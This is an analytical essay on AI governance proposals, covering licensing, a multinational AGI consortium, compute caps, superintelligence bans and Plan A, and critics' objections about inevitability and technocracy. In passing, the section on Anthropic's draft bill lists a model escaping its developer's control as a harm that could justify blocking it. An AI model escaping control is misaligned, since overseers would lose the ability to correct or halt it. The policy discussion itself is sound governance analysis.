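A company in the United States needs no federal licence to train or sell a model of any size. A licensing law would end this freedom to enter the market. It would also shift the burden of proof from officials, who must now make a case against a model they suspect is dangerous, to developers, who would have to make a case for it. If the evidence were unclear, the model would stay off the market.

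The field had a detailed version of this idea by July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed that experts, companies and officials agree on safety standards, that developers register and report what they are building, and that a regulator enforce the standards, possibly through licences. A licence for release would resemble the approval a drug company needs before it can sell a medicine. The paper said that licensing release might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model before its release, and because companies often use new models internally or try them out on small groups first.

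They therefore considered a second licence, for development. To get it, a company might have to show that it could protect its models from theft and that it assessed the risks before each new training run. Licences at such an early stage are less common, but the US government requires a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft. It also registers and inspects most people who keep the most dangerous germs and toxins.

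Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger, and that licensing would be justified only for the riskiest activities. They also warned that regulation can increase the power of established companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Without such help, licensing could leave the market with fewer and stronger competitors.

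Licensing was popular in Washington for a time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval rules for AI might work, notes that Sam Altman endorsed licensing requirements in testimony to the Senate, as did Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made licences part of their framework for an AI law. Defenders of the field can cite Altman's support as evidence that the head of a frontier developer thought the government could change the terms of competition, but a leading company also has a commercial reason to like rules that newcomers will struggle to meet.

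Aguirre later worked out a fuller scheme that classifies systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. GPT-4, for example, counts as strong only in generality, and a self-driving car only in autonomy.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three respects | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on use |
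| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guarantee of bounded risk, controllability and a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Most software would fall in the bottom tiers and face few demands or none. A company could avoid the expense of the third tier by removing one of the three properties, for example by building a highly intelligent and wide-ranging adviser that takes no action without a person. The scheme would make some kinds of AI much cheaper to develop than others, and so influence which kinds are built as well as how fast AI develops.

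Congress has not passed a licensing law. The most developed pre-approval bill of 2025 and 2026 is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would require developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a federal evaluation programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Publishing a model for anyone to download would count as deploying it. The bill also calls for a plan to continuously monitor hardware and cloud computing. It falls short of a full licence because developers would have to take part in the evaluation but not pass it.

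In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would bring the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Unlike a licence, a power to halt allows a model to go on sale first, and officials must act if they want to remove it.

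The most radical of the recent bills would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes to ban superintelligence, which it defines broadly enough to include systems that merely match human abilities across many fields, or what most people call AGI. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. But the plan was less complete than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. When Sanders announced it, its sponsors had not released the full text, and it was unclear how much support it would attract, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders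 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a milder proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 it was circulating. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would take the case to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency or official could suspend the model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, though the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on their findings.

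Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called this draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is also weaker than what Anderljung and colleagues had discussed three years earlier, because it would leave the burden of proof with the government. A developer that circulates such a draft plainly thinks law can constrain the industry. But most of the competition would continue as before, because developers could still sell a rushed model that posed no provable and imminent threat.

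Anthropic suspended access to two of its most advanced models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The episode is little evidence of what AI safety researchers believe, but it shows that a government can interrupt the race with powers it already has.

### One laboratory in place of many

A joint project would replace competing developers with one, much like putting Alexander's polluted lake under a single owner. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving a consortium of states a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI and dividing the benefits equitably among its members.

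They explicitly declined to address whether a moratorium on all other advanced development was politically feasible, so their paper alone does little to rebut the permanence reading. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) went further and proposed both the mechanisms and a timetable.

Miotti's plan has two compute thresholds. Above the higher one, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, only MAGIC could develop AI. Between the two, a company could go ahead if it convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Most AI development falls below the lower threshold and would not be affected. Miotti took the idea of a fixed limit on risk from nuclear regulation, where a company must show that a proposed reactor would raise the cancer risk of people living nearby by less than a set amount.

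Miotti conceded that AI experts do not yet know how to show that an advanced system is safe. So if regulators applied his rule strictly, companies could not build anything in the middle band either, and the consortium's effective monopoly would start at the lower threshold.

Inside MAGIC, scientists from the member countries would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, studying how to control powerful AI. They could take as long as they needed, because no rival could lawfully overtake them. The member states would also maintain a "kill switch", an emergency system that officials could use to halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use, and would test it in regular drills. In one of Miotti's examples, the government pretends that users have found a way to make ChatGPT carry out dangerous cyberattacks, contacts OpenAI, and has the service withdrawn for a few minutes.

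His timetable began with one major country, such as the United States or Britain, imposing a national cap and building its own emergency system. That country would then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit, six months after the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the first summit. States that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips, and possibly sanctions. None of this happened, but he did not believe that corporate competition in advanced AI was permanent, since he expected the major powers to end it within twelve months.

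The delay has made the same proposal harder to carry out. Miotti described 10²⁴ FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, and only a few companies were working above that level when he wrote. Two years later, dozens of models had passed it, and anyone could download many of them.

A later plan, *A Narrow Path*, keeps the central idea. *Keep the Future Human* says it would send all frontier development through a single international entity, with outright prohibitions where Aguirre prefers graduated rules. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own. He is wary of uniting the industry by merging a national government with its leading AI companies. He admits that his own chip controls would look, within one country, rather like nationalising computation, but he thinks this much safer than nationalising the most powerful AI. Scher and colleagues would leave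 data centres in private hands, and mention a globally monitored AI project only as one possible condition for lifting their ban.

Of the three kinds of measure, a joint project changes the industry most, because it replaces private ownership of the most advanced work with state control. Its supporters evidently see that rivalry depends on how many independent developers there are and who owns them, which is part of what the critics who make the origin reading want the field to recognise. But the supporters recognise this while designing a remedy, and say little about how AI development came to belong to a handful of companies.

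### A change of mind around 2023

All these plans date from 2023 or later, after the criticisms by Chiang and by Cremer and Kemp. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the draft treaty that accompanied Miotti's plan, says there had been few attempts to draft concrete proposals, despite widespread interest in international governance. If that is right, critics who looked for structural proposals before 2023 would have found few.

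The best evidence about the earlier period comes from inside the field, in an essay that Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published in December 2022 called *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace addressed people who already thought that advanced AI might kill everyone, and asked why so few of them had seriously considered slowing it down. The reasons she had heard included that coordination was hopeless, that less careful developers would take the lead, and that a campaign for restraint would antagonise AI researchers whose goodwill the field needed. She answered the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by listing several that people have held back, including human cloning, some kinds of genetic engineering, and nuclear power.

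Grace's essay supports the critics better than most of the evidence they cite, because she knew the AI safety community well, shared its fears, and thought its reluctance to consider restraint was a mistake. When she wrote it, at least part of the field did habitually treat competition as permanent.

It did not describe everyone, even then. Bostrom had discussed international collaboration on superintelligence in his 2014 book. Among the reasons Grace reported, the belief that coordination is hopeless comes close to treating competition as permanent, but the fear of annoying AI researchers is a judgment about tactics, which might change as soon as the political situation does.

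The political situation changed soon after Grace's essay, which appeared a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The moratorium letter followed in March 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* in July, and the MAGIC papers in the autumn. It is hard to tell how many people changed their beliefs about competition and how many had always thought it could be changed but now saw governments willing to listen. The second group's earlier silence was not good evidence that they thought competition was natural.

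Morozov wrote in June 2023, when the moratorium letter was three months old and most of the detailed plans had yet to appear. Critics writing after 2023 have less excuse for claiming that the field sees competition as permanent, and they have to explain why people in the field keep drafting treaties to change it.

### How much of the field supports such plans

The origins of these plans count against the objection that they come from a few enthusiasts. MIRI is one of the oldest organisations devoted to AI risk, and for most of its history it worked on the mathematics of making AI safe. The Future of Life Institute is among the best-known groups in the field. *Frontier AI Regulation* also came from the centre of the field. Its first author works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his 23 co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

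But the most central of these papers also has the mildest proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* treats licensing as an option that may become justified, and states that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing all its claims. The MIRI treaty would go much further, but its four authors all work on the same team. Support for restructuring the industry seems to narrow as the restructuring becomes more drastic, although the authorship of a few papers is a crude measure.

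Besides licensing, joint projects and a halt, Scher and colleagues list rival proposals to help defenders adopt AI early and to race ahead while slowing down opponents. For the second they cite Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Someone who wants one side to win the race may still think it could be stopped, but has decided not to try. Many other researchers work on problems they hope to solve while the race continues. Scher and colleagues mention the plan to have AI systems do much of the safety research. This was the goal of a team that OpenAI has since disbanded, and it remains a focus of a team at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues think the plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

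The surveys are of limited help because they mostly covered other questions. Anderljung and colleagues cite one in which 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed, at least somewhat, that AGI laboratories should assess a model's risks before releasing it, and 94 per cent thought they should do so before training it. Experts could support such assessments without wanting fewer laboratories or a limit on what laboratories can build. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. The signatories included public figures and ordinary members of the public as well as researchers, so the total does not measure opinion within the field.

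Spending would be a better guide to an organisation's priorities than endorsements, because it is harder to fake. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants, but that figure covers all work on potential risks from AI up to 2021, before most of these plans existed. An up-to-date count would have to separate grants for caps, licences and joint projects from grants for making particular systems safer. If the first category turned out to be tiny, critics could fairly say that the field thinks changing the industry is possible but hardly worth funding.

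## The reply that the proposals still assume AGI will be built

Critics can accept that AI safety researchers want to reorganise the industry and still object that their proposals let it pursue AGI. If a licensing law halved the number of developers, the remaining developers would still be trying to build AGI. This objection is the destination reading of the charge, and caps and licences do not refute it just by being drastic.

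### AGI as the default goal

*Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and describes six traps. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the term seem to agree about what they are working towards when they don't. Another is the "goal lottery", in which a research community adopts a goal because of incentives or luck rather than merit. A third, "generality debt", builds up when the promise of a system that can do everything lets developers put off deciding what it should do. The paper favours many specific goals, chosen with more help from other disciplines and from the communities that AI affects.

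The AI Now Institute applies a similar criticism to policy in *Artificial Power* (2025), the longer report that includes *The AGI Mythology*. It calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", because a future machine that is valuable enough can seem to justify almost any sacrifice now. If that is right, a safety plan that promises AGI later, and under better management, leaves that justification in place.

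Neither work shows that a particular safety proposal assumes AGI will be built. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a way to check. It defines a proposal's assumptions as the conditions the proposal presumes to be true, and points out that a false assumption can undermine a whole plan. The study compares five American proposals, including *Frontier AI Regulation*, OpenAI's 2023 account of how it manages risk, and *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which AI Now wrote with two other campaigning organisations. For each proposal, the researchers asked why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how. They did not ask whether anyone should build the most advanced systems.

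Two of their five cases differ in the way critics care about, which is whether a proposal depends on AGI being built. OpenAI's plan includes research on how to control superintelligence, and its main checks apply to the decision to release a model, not to earlier decisions about training. *Zero Trust* would have the government enforce existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition, prohibit some uses of AI, and intervene in the structure of the market. Officials could do all of this, and it would be just as useful, if nobody ever built AGI, whereas OpenAI's research on superintelligence would have nothing to study.

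To test whether any of these plans assumes AGI will be built, we can ask whether it would achieve its aim if everyone decided never to build AGI. A treaty against superintelligence would, but a joint laboratory set up to develop AGI would not.

### What would end each restriction

The conditions for lifting a restriction are good evidence of what its supporters expect to happen afterwards. If a ban expires after a set time, they presumably expect developers to resume. If it ends when somebody proves that the technology is safe, they have more or less accepted that people will build it, though they leave the timing open. If lifting the ban requires public consent, people can refuse even a safe machine. A permanent ban is a decision never to build the technology.

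Several of the plans with the clearest conditions are recent. The Future of Life Institute published one of them, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025, and it drew tens of thousands of signatures late that year. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would stay in place at least until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

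The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026. *AI 2040* introduces it as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Bernie Sanders has backed two relevant plans. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The second plan is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September 2026.

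Many of the conditions concern alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to have.

| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 moratorium letter | The passing of six months | Fixed delay |
| Plan A | Near-certainty that AI systems are aligned, expected around 2040 | Proof of safety, with a target date |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse | Proof of safety |
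| Aguirre's plan | The science and institutions to go ahead safely, and a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole | Proof of safety and public consent |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Proof of safety and public consent |
| Data centre moratorium | A law that expressly ends it | Consent, through Congress |
| MAGIC | Nothing, for outside developers; the consortium itself may continue | Nothing |
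| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the ban | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the pause on other advanced AI | A working regulator with clear rules and a process for reviewing models | Proof of safety, model by model |

Only the 2023 letter proposes a simple fixed delay. Dario Amodei, who still calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable", has suggested much shorter ones. Common Dreams reports that his proposals of November 2026 included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Delays of this kind most plainly assume that AGI will be built, since developers only have to wait.

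MAGIC and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act both have "nothing" in the last column, but for opposite reasons. MAGIC's monopoly would have no end date because the consortium would always do the work. Its name includes AGI and its plan covers how to share the benefits, which suggests that its founders don't think humanity might do without AGI. The criticism therefore applies to MAGIC almost completely, although the member states could keep their scientists on safety research for as long as they liked.

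### Plan A and its need for AGI

The criticism fits Plan A even better. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, describes the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China find an estimated 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s companies train more capable systems under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the greatest human geniuses and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, they let AI decide questions such as whether anyone may launch nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence soon follows.

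The plan's 2040 date is for superintelligence. AGI arrives some years earlier, and the rest of the plan depends on it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and in the plan genius-level systems do most of the alignment research and produce the wealth for a "citizen's dividend". The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. People would need the money, because only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

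Plan A would substantially change how companies compete. They would have to publish their algorithms, and none could exceed the ceiling to get ahead. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. But if the people in the scenario decided against AGI, Plan A could not solve alignment on schedule or pay the dividend. It assumes AGI in the strict sense that Narayanan and colleagues give the word.

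The AI Futures Project also considered a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. A passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040* says that the best versions of Plan S "acknowledge that the deal will eventually end". The world would stop making frontier systems more capable, spend several years thinking and planning, and then resume. Plan S therefore still leads to AGI, as Plan A does, but after a longer pause.

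In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, some readers questioned the assumption that AGI will be built. One suggested that people should perhaps not be aiming to build superintelligence "in a few decades" at all. Another wanted governments to dissolve the AI laboratories and make it illegal to found new ones. A member of the project answered the second reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". People in the field therefore disagree about whether to build superintelligence, though a comment thread cannot show how common that disagreement is. The first reader's own idea was to copy the minds of some smart and wise people into computers and trust them to modify themselves into something that would prevent artificial superintelligence, which still relies on something much more powerful than people.

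### Safety as the only condition

The treaty by Scher and colleagues is a harder case. Its title opposes the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which suggests that there will be a right time, and in the conclusion they look forward to making superintelligence beneficial "when eventually developed". The conditions in the table also suggest this, since they all concern whether development can safely resume. Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems, but they do not require that people want superintelligence.

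In practice, however, the treaty would stop AGI for a long time. It aims to halt progress before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades. During that time nobody could lawfully compete to build AGI, so the treaty would do much more than change the rules of the race. Unlike Plan A, the treaty doesn't need AGI for anything. If the right time to build AGI never came, the treaty would still have prevented the disaster that Scher and colleagues fear.

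It would be unfair to put much weight on the word "premature". A treaty that uses that word is easier to sign than one that uses "never", particularly for a government that hopes superintelligence will one day cure its citizens' diseases. The same authors think that leaders may eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Predicting that the treaty might fail in this way doesn't commit anyone to wanting that result.

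Still, Scher and colleagues could have provided for a refusal to build superintelligence in their list of conditions for ending the ban, and they did not. If every expert agreed in 2060 that the alignment problem had been solved, but most people still preferred to live without superintelligence, nothing in the conditions would help them. The initial members of the treaty's governing council, the United States and China, could listen to them or ignore them. The criticism applies to the treaty's account of how the ban ends, but to almost nothing the treaty would do before then.

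### Consent, and something else to build

The *Statement on Superintelligence* deals with the people of 2060 better because it has a second condition, so safety alone would not be enough to end the prohibition. The prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, but nothing in the sentence requires anyone to lift it once they do. Someone who never wants superintelligence can therefore sign the *Statement* without contradiction, and so can someone who wants it in fifteen years.

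That breadth helps explain why so many different people could sign, and it limits what their signatures show. The *Statement* also doesn't define strong public support or specify which public has to give it. But it treats whether to build superintelligence as an open question, so the destination reading is wrong about it.

The statement is only one sentence long, so it gives little detail about what AI should be for. Aguirre gives a much fuller answer. He wants developers to build "tool AI", controllable systems that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties behind his licensing tiers. AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, qualifies because it is so narrow. Tool AI can still be dangerous, and Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

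*Keep the Future Human* gives about as many pages to what people should build instead of AGI as to how they should prevent it. In *Engineering the future*, it argues that medicine does not need an artificial biologist, because real biologists would make good use of better tools. It admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". To spread the benefits of AI, it suggests AI developed by governments or non-profits, payments to the people whose data trains the models, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies. It also proposes AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of the company's.

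These suggestions concern what AI does, whom it serves and who owns it, the kind of work critics say is missing. They are brief, and Aguirre is much less specific about a public shareholding than about a chip's permission to run. But they make it hard to say that he has merely postponed AGI, which he calls "far from inevitable". He does allow that it might be built later. He proposes not to replace humanity with machines "at least for a while!", and thinks people might eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems. By then they should know how to do it safely, and humanity as a whole should make the decision. A critic who objects even to that would have to explain why future generations should not have the choice.

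A better objection to tool AI is that it may not be very different from AGI. Aguirre would allow several systems, none of them close to AGI, to work together under human supervision as a highly general and highly capable whole. He would also allow general systems at a human level, as long as they were not superhuman. A general assistant that can discuss tax law, write software and plan an experiment lacks the single specified task that Gebru and Torres ask for, even if it never acts without permission. Aguirre removes autonomy from the usual goal but keeps much of the generality that these critics distrust.

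Sanders's data centre bill would keep its moratorium in place until Congress passed a law expressly ending it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the bill as requiring a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people". To decide what ensures prosperity, Congress would have to consider what AI is for. Its answer might or might not allow AGI, and the moratorium would work the same way in either case.

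### A permanent ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban as permanent and the pause on other advanced AI as temporary. The sponsors' summary gives no test that a developer could pass to be allowed to build superintelligence. Anyone who tried to build it could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also try to stop superintelligence in other countries through treaties, work with allies and export controls.

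No American law is strictly permanent, because a later Congress can repeal it. But a supporter of AGI would then have to persuade both houses to change the law, whereas today a company can start work without permission. The Act's broad definition also covers AGI, so if the Act passed in that form, building AGI would be illegal even if developers stopped short of superintelligence.

The destination reading is plainly false of this plan, but it is less clear that the defenders can count the plan as work from their own field. Sanders and Casar are politicians, and their motives include opposition to what the press release calls "AI oligarchs". Their plan shows that people who take the danger of superintelligence seriously can refuse to build it, but not that AI safety researchers do. Aguirre's essay and the *Statement* are better evidence of that, though both have close ties to the same organisation,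 the Future of Life Institute.

### The reply that the forecast is conditional

Defenders have a more general answer, which would also cover the other proposals. When AI safety writers say AGI is coming, they usually mean that it will come unless somebody stops it. In the same way, a doctor warns that an infection will spread without antibiotics so that the patient will take them and prevent it. Aguirre writes that superintelligence is "rapidly approaching on our current path", and AI Futures Project gives 2030 as the date only for a world without decisive action by the two governments.

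The logic of this reply is sound. "If nobody acts, AGI will arrive" and "AGI will arrive" are different claims, and only the second treats the outcome as settled. How much choice a conditional claim leaves also depends on what would make its condition false. Bostrom's completion conjecture is conditional too, but its condition fails only if technological development stops. For Aguirre, a limit on computation and some new liability rules would be enough, and the rest of technology could continue. His view therefore leaves far more room for choice than Bostrom's.

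Plan A also depends on a forecast that even a successful halt would not last. It says that a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so" and start another dangerous race. Alexander gives the reasons. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about three decades in all, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. China or the United States might hide 1.5 per cent of its chips and use them to reach superintelligence in secret, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than ten years. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would let smaller and smaller groups build dangerous systems.

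If a treaty has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 40 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years and a 5 per cent chance of surviving for a century, so planning for a permanent halt would be unrealistic. With a yearly risk of half a per cent, its chance of surviving the century would be 61 per cent. These figures assume that nobody replaces a treaty that has collapsed, but governments did replace the first START treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Scher and colleagues model their preamble, has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has worked imperfectly, since a few countries have built nuclear weapons since it began, and one secret superintelligence might be enough to make an AI treaty worthless.

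It is reasonable to expect that any halt will fail, but the evidence does not come close to settling the question. That expectation also weakens the conditional reply. "AGI will come unless we stop it, and we can't stop it for long" is conditional in form but in practice means that AGI will come, so critics who read Plan A that way are reading it correctly.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that even if a treaty held, delaying AI for too long would do more harm than good. More time spent on alignment lowers the risk from AI, but the accumulated risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters rises and eventually outweighs the benefit, which he expects to take decades, not centuries. He also thinks that preventing technological progress is historically among the worst bets a society can make. Alexander therefore partly believes both that technology is impossible to stop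 and that stopping it would be wrong, two beliefs that Cremer and Kemp could not tell apart. Only the first is a forecast, and the conditional reply cannot excuse the second, because wanting AGI is a choice of goal.

### Whether a ban keeps AGI at the centre

Critics can answer that even the Sanders and Casar plan organises policy around AGI. To enforce a law against AGI, officials have to define it, measure how close each model has come to it and hire experts who understand it. Any system that falls short of the definition then looks acceptable by comparison. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to today's AI systems, which it treats as safe. A worker whose employer uses one of those systems to monitor her, or a tenant whose landlord uses one to reject her application, might not consider it safe.

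Defining what to ban is a real problem. The Act would cover systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Aguirre says that AI already surpasses people in many general tests of intellectual ability. Depending on how a court read "broad", the ban might apply to products that millions of people use every day, or to no existing system. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would expect this problem in a law that depends on a term whose users disagree about its meaning. Scher and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by limiting computation, so that inspectors need not decide whether a system counts as superintelligent, but their limit also covers models that nobody would call superintelligent.

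But this answer replaces the original complaint, that safety proposals assume AGI will be built, with a different one, that they pay AGI too much attention. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes chemical weapons the focus of a lot of official work, and nobody takes that as evidence that its drafters thought nerve gas was the goal of chemistry. A person can believe that a danger deserves its own law without believing that the danger is inevitable, or even likely.

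The critics' point has some force as a complaint about priorities, since a legislature has limited time and a ban on future AI systems does nothing about who owns the present ones. *Zero Trust AI Governance* would start with the present ones. The seriousness of the complaint depends on whether attention to AGI displaces work on present systems, and Sanders's record is some evidence that it need not. Within six months he proposed both a halt to data centres until Congress protects the public and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Aguirre also discusses public ownership in the same essay as his compute caps. The complaint is fairer when applied to MAGIC and Plan A, which would use the best researchers and an international agreement to reach AGI, and would put off anything else people might want from AI until AGI had arrived.

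## The reply that the proposals put experts in place of democratic choice

If a treaty ended the race to build AGI, somebody would still have to decide how much computing power is too much, how small a risk is small enough, and when the restrictions could end. Critics complain that AI safety proposals give these decisions to scientists, regulators and heads of government, so the public would get a safer industry but no more say over what it makes. This is technocratic control, in which experts or officials decide on grounds of expertise and ordinary people have little part.

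The complaint that the proposals replace democratic choice with expert judgment is separate from the complaint about AGI. It concerns who makes the decision, so it would still apply if a panel of experts banned AGI permanently, and it would not apply if voters approved AGI in a referendum.

### Pace and direction

A decision about pace concerns how fast AI advances. An example would be a law that banned training any model more capable than today's best until 2030. Under such a law, the model released in 2030 could be the one that would otherwise have come out in 2027, with the same owners and customers.

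A decision about direction concerns what developers build AI to do, for whom and under whose ownership. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a way for the public to make such a decision. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then, during a two-year term, select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies could ignore the selection, but they would have to give up federal contracts that required it. The plan would change how models behave without slowing developers down or changing who owns the models.

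The pace and direction of AI development affect each other, since a cap on training compute makes small, specialised models more attractive. But if the public voted every year on the maximum size of a training run, it would control the pace and still have no say in whether schools use AI to help teachers or replace them.

Some critics think nobody should settle the pace of AI development without settling who decides it. In *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026), the campaign group Eumans objects to AI being developed on terms set almost entirely by a few companies and two governments. It credited Dario Amodei for calling in September 2026 for development to slow. But his three proposed steps could all happen without consulting the public: evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards among laboratories in democratic countries, and coordination with China where possible.

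### Whether AI safety writers favour experts

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, tried to find out what different camps assume about who should govern AI. They compared three manifesto-like texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, for people worried about extinction; Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, for those who want AI to advance as fast as possible; and the research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, for critics of present-day AI. They read each text along four dimensions:

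- the future society it hopes for or fears
- its view of the present social order, including who wins, who loses and which values matter
- the role it gives to science and technology
- how far it treats AI's development as inevitable, and how much room it leaves for people to change it

They found that MIRI's text describes a future in which misaligned superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone, with a narrow chance to prevent this through a global "off switch" for AI development. They concluded that MIRI's solution "implicitly privileges technocratic governance and centralised global coordination". Andreessen's solution, by contrast, favours markets and entrepreneurs, and DAIR's favours participation led by marginalised communities.

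There is good evidence that the proposals are centralising, because a global off switch would need somebody to coordinate it. The evidence that they are technocratic is weaker. MIRI doesn't call for rule by experts in any of the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, and in one it complains that the research community isn't approaching the problem seriously. They also acknowledge that, on MIRI's account, survival depends on collective political will, which is not a technical matter.

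Their other main finding is that all three texts, including DAIR's, show determinism. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments intervene. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets and technology as the only road to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities resist and gain more power over research. If warnings of this kind are deterministic, Gebru's institute is open to much the same charge as the people she criticises.

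But the predictions by MIRI and DAIR both contain an "unless", so they are conditional, like Aguirre's warning about superintelligence. "Deterministic" is too strong a word for them. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more persuasive when they complain that each text offers only one way to avoid the outcome it predicts. MIRI's readers have to choose between an off switch and probable extinction, and voters don't have much of a choice when only one option is tolerable. Whether that is MIRI's fault depends on whether its forecast is right, which we can't establish by analyzing its language.

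Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot, and it covers only one text per camp. The AI safety text comes from MIRI, one of the strictest organisations in the field. In an essay they could have chosen instead, Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev propose judging AI policy by its observable results and replacing fixed risk categories with continuous monitoring, which would also need plenty of experts.

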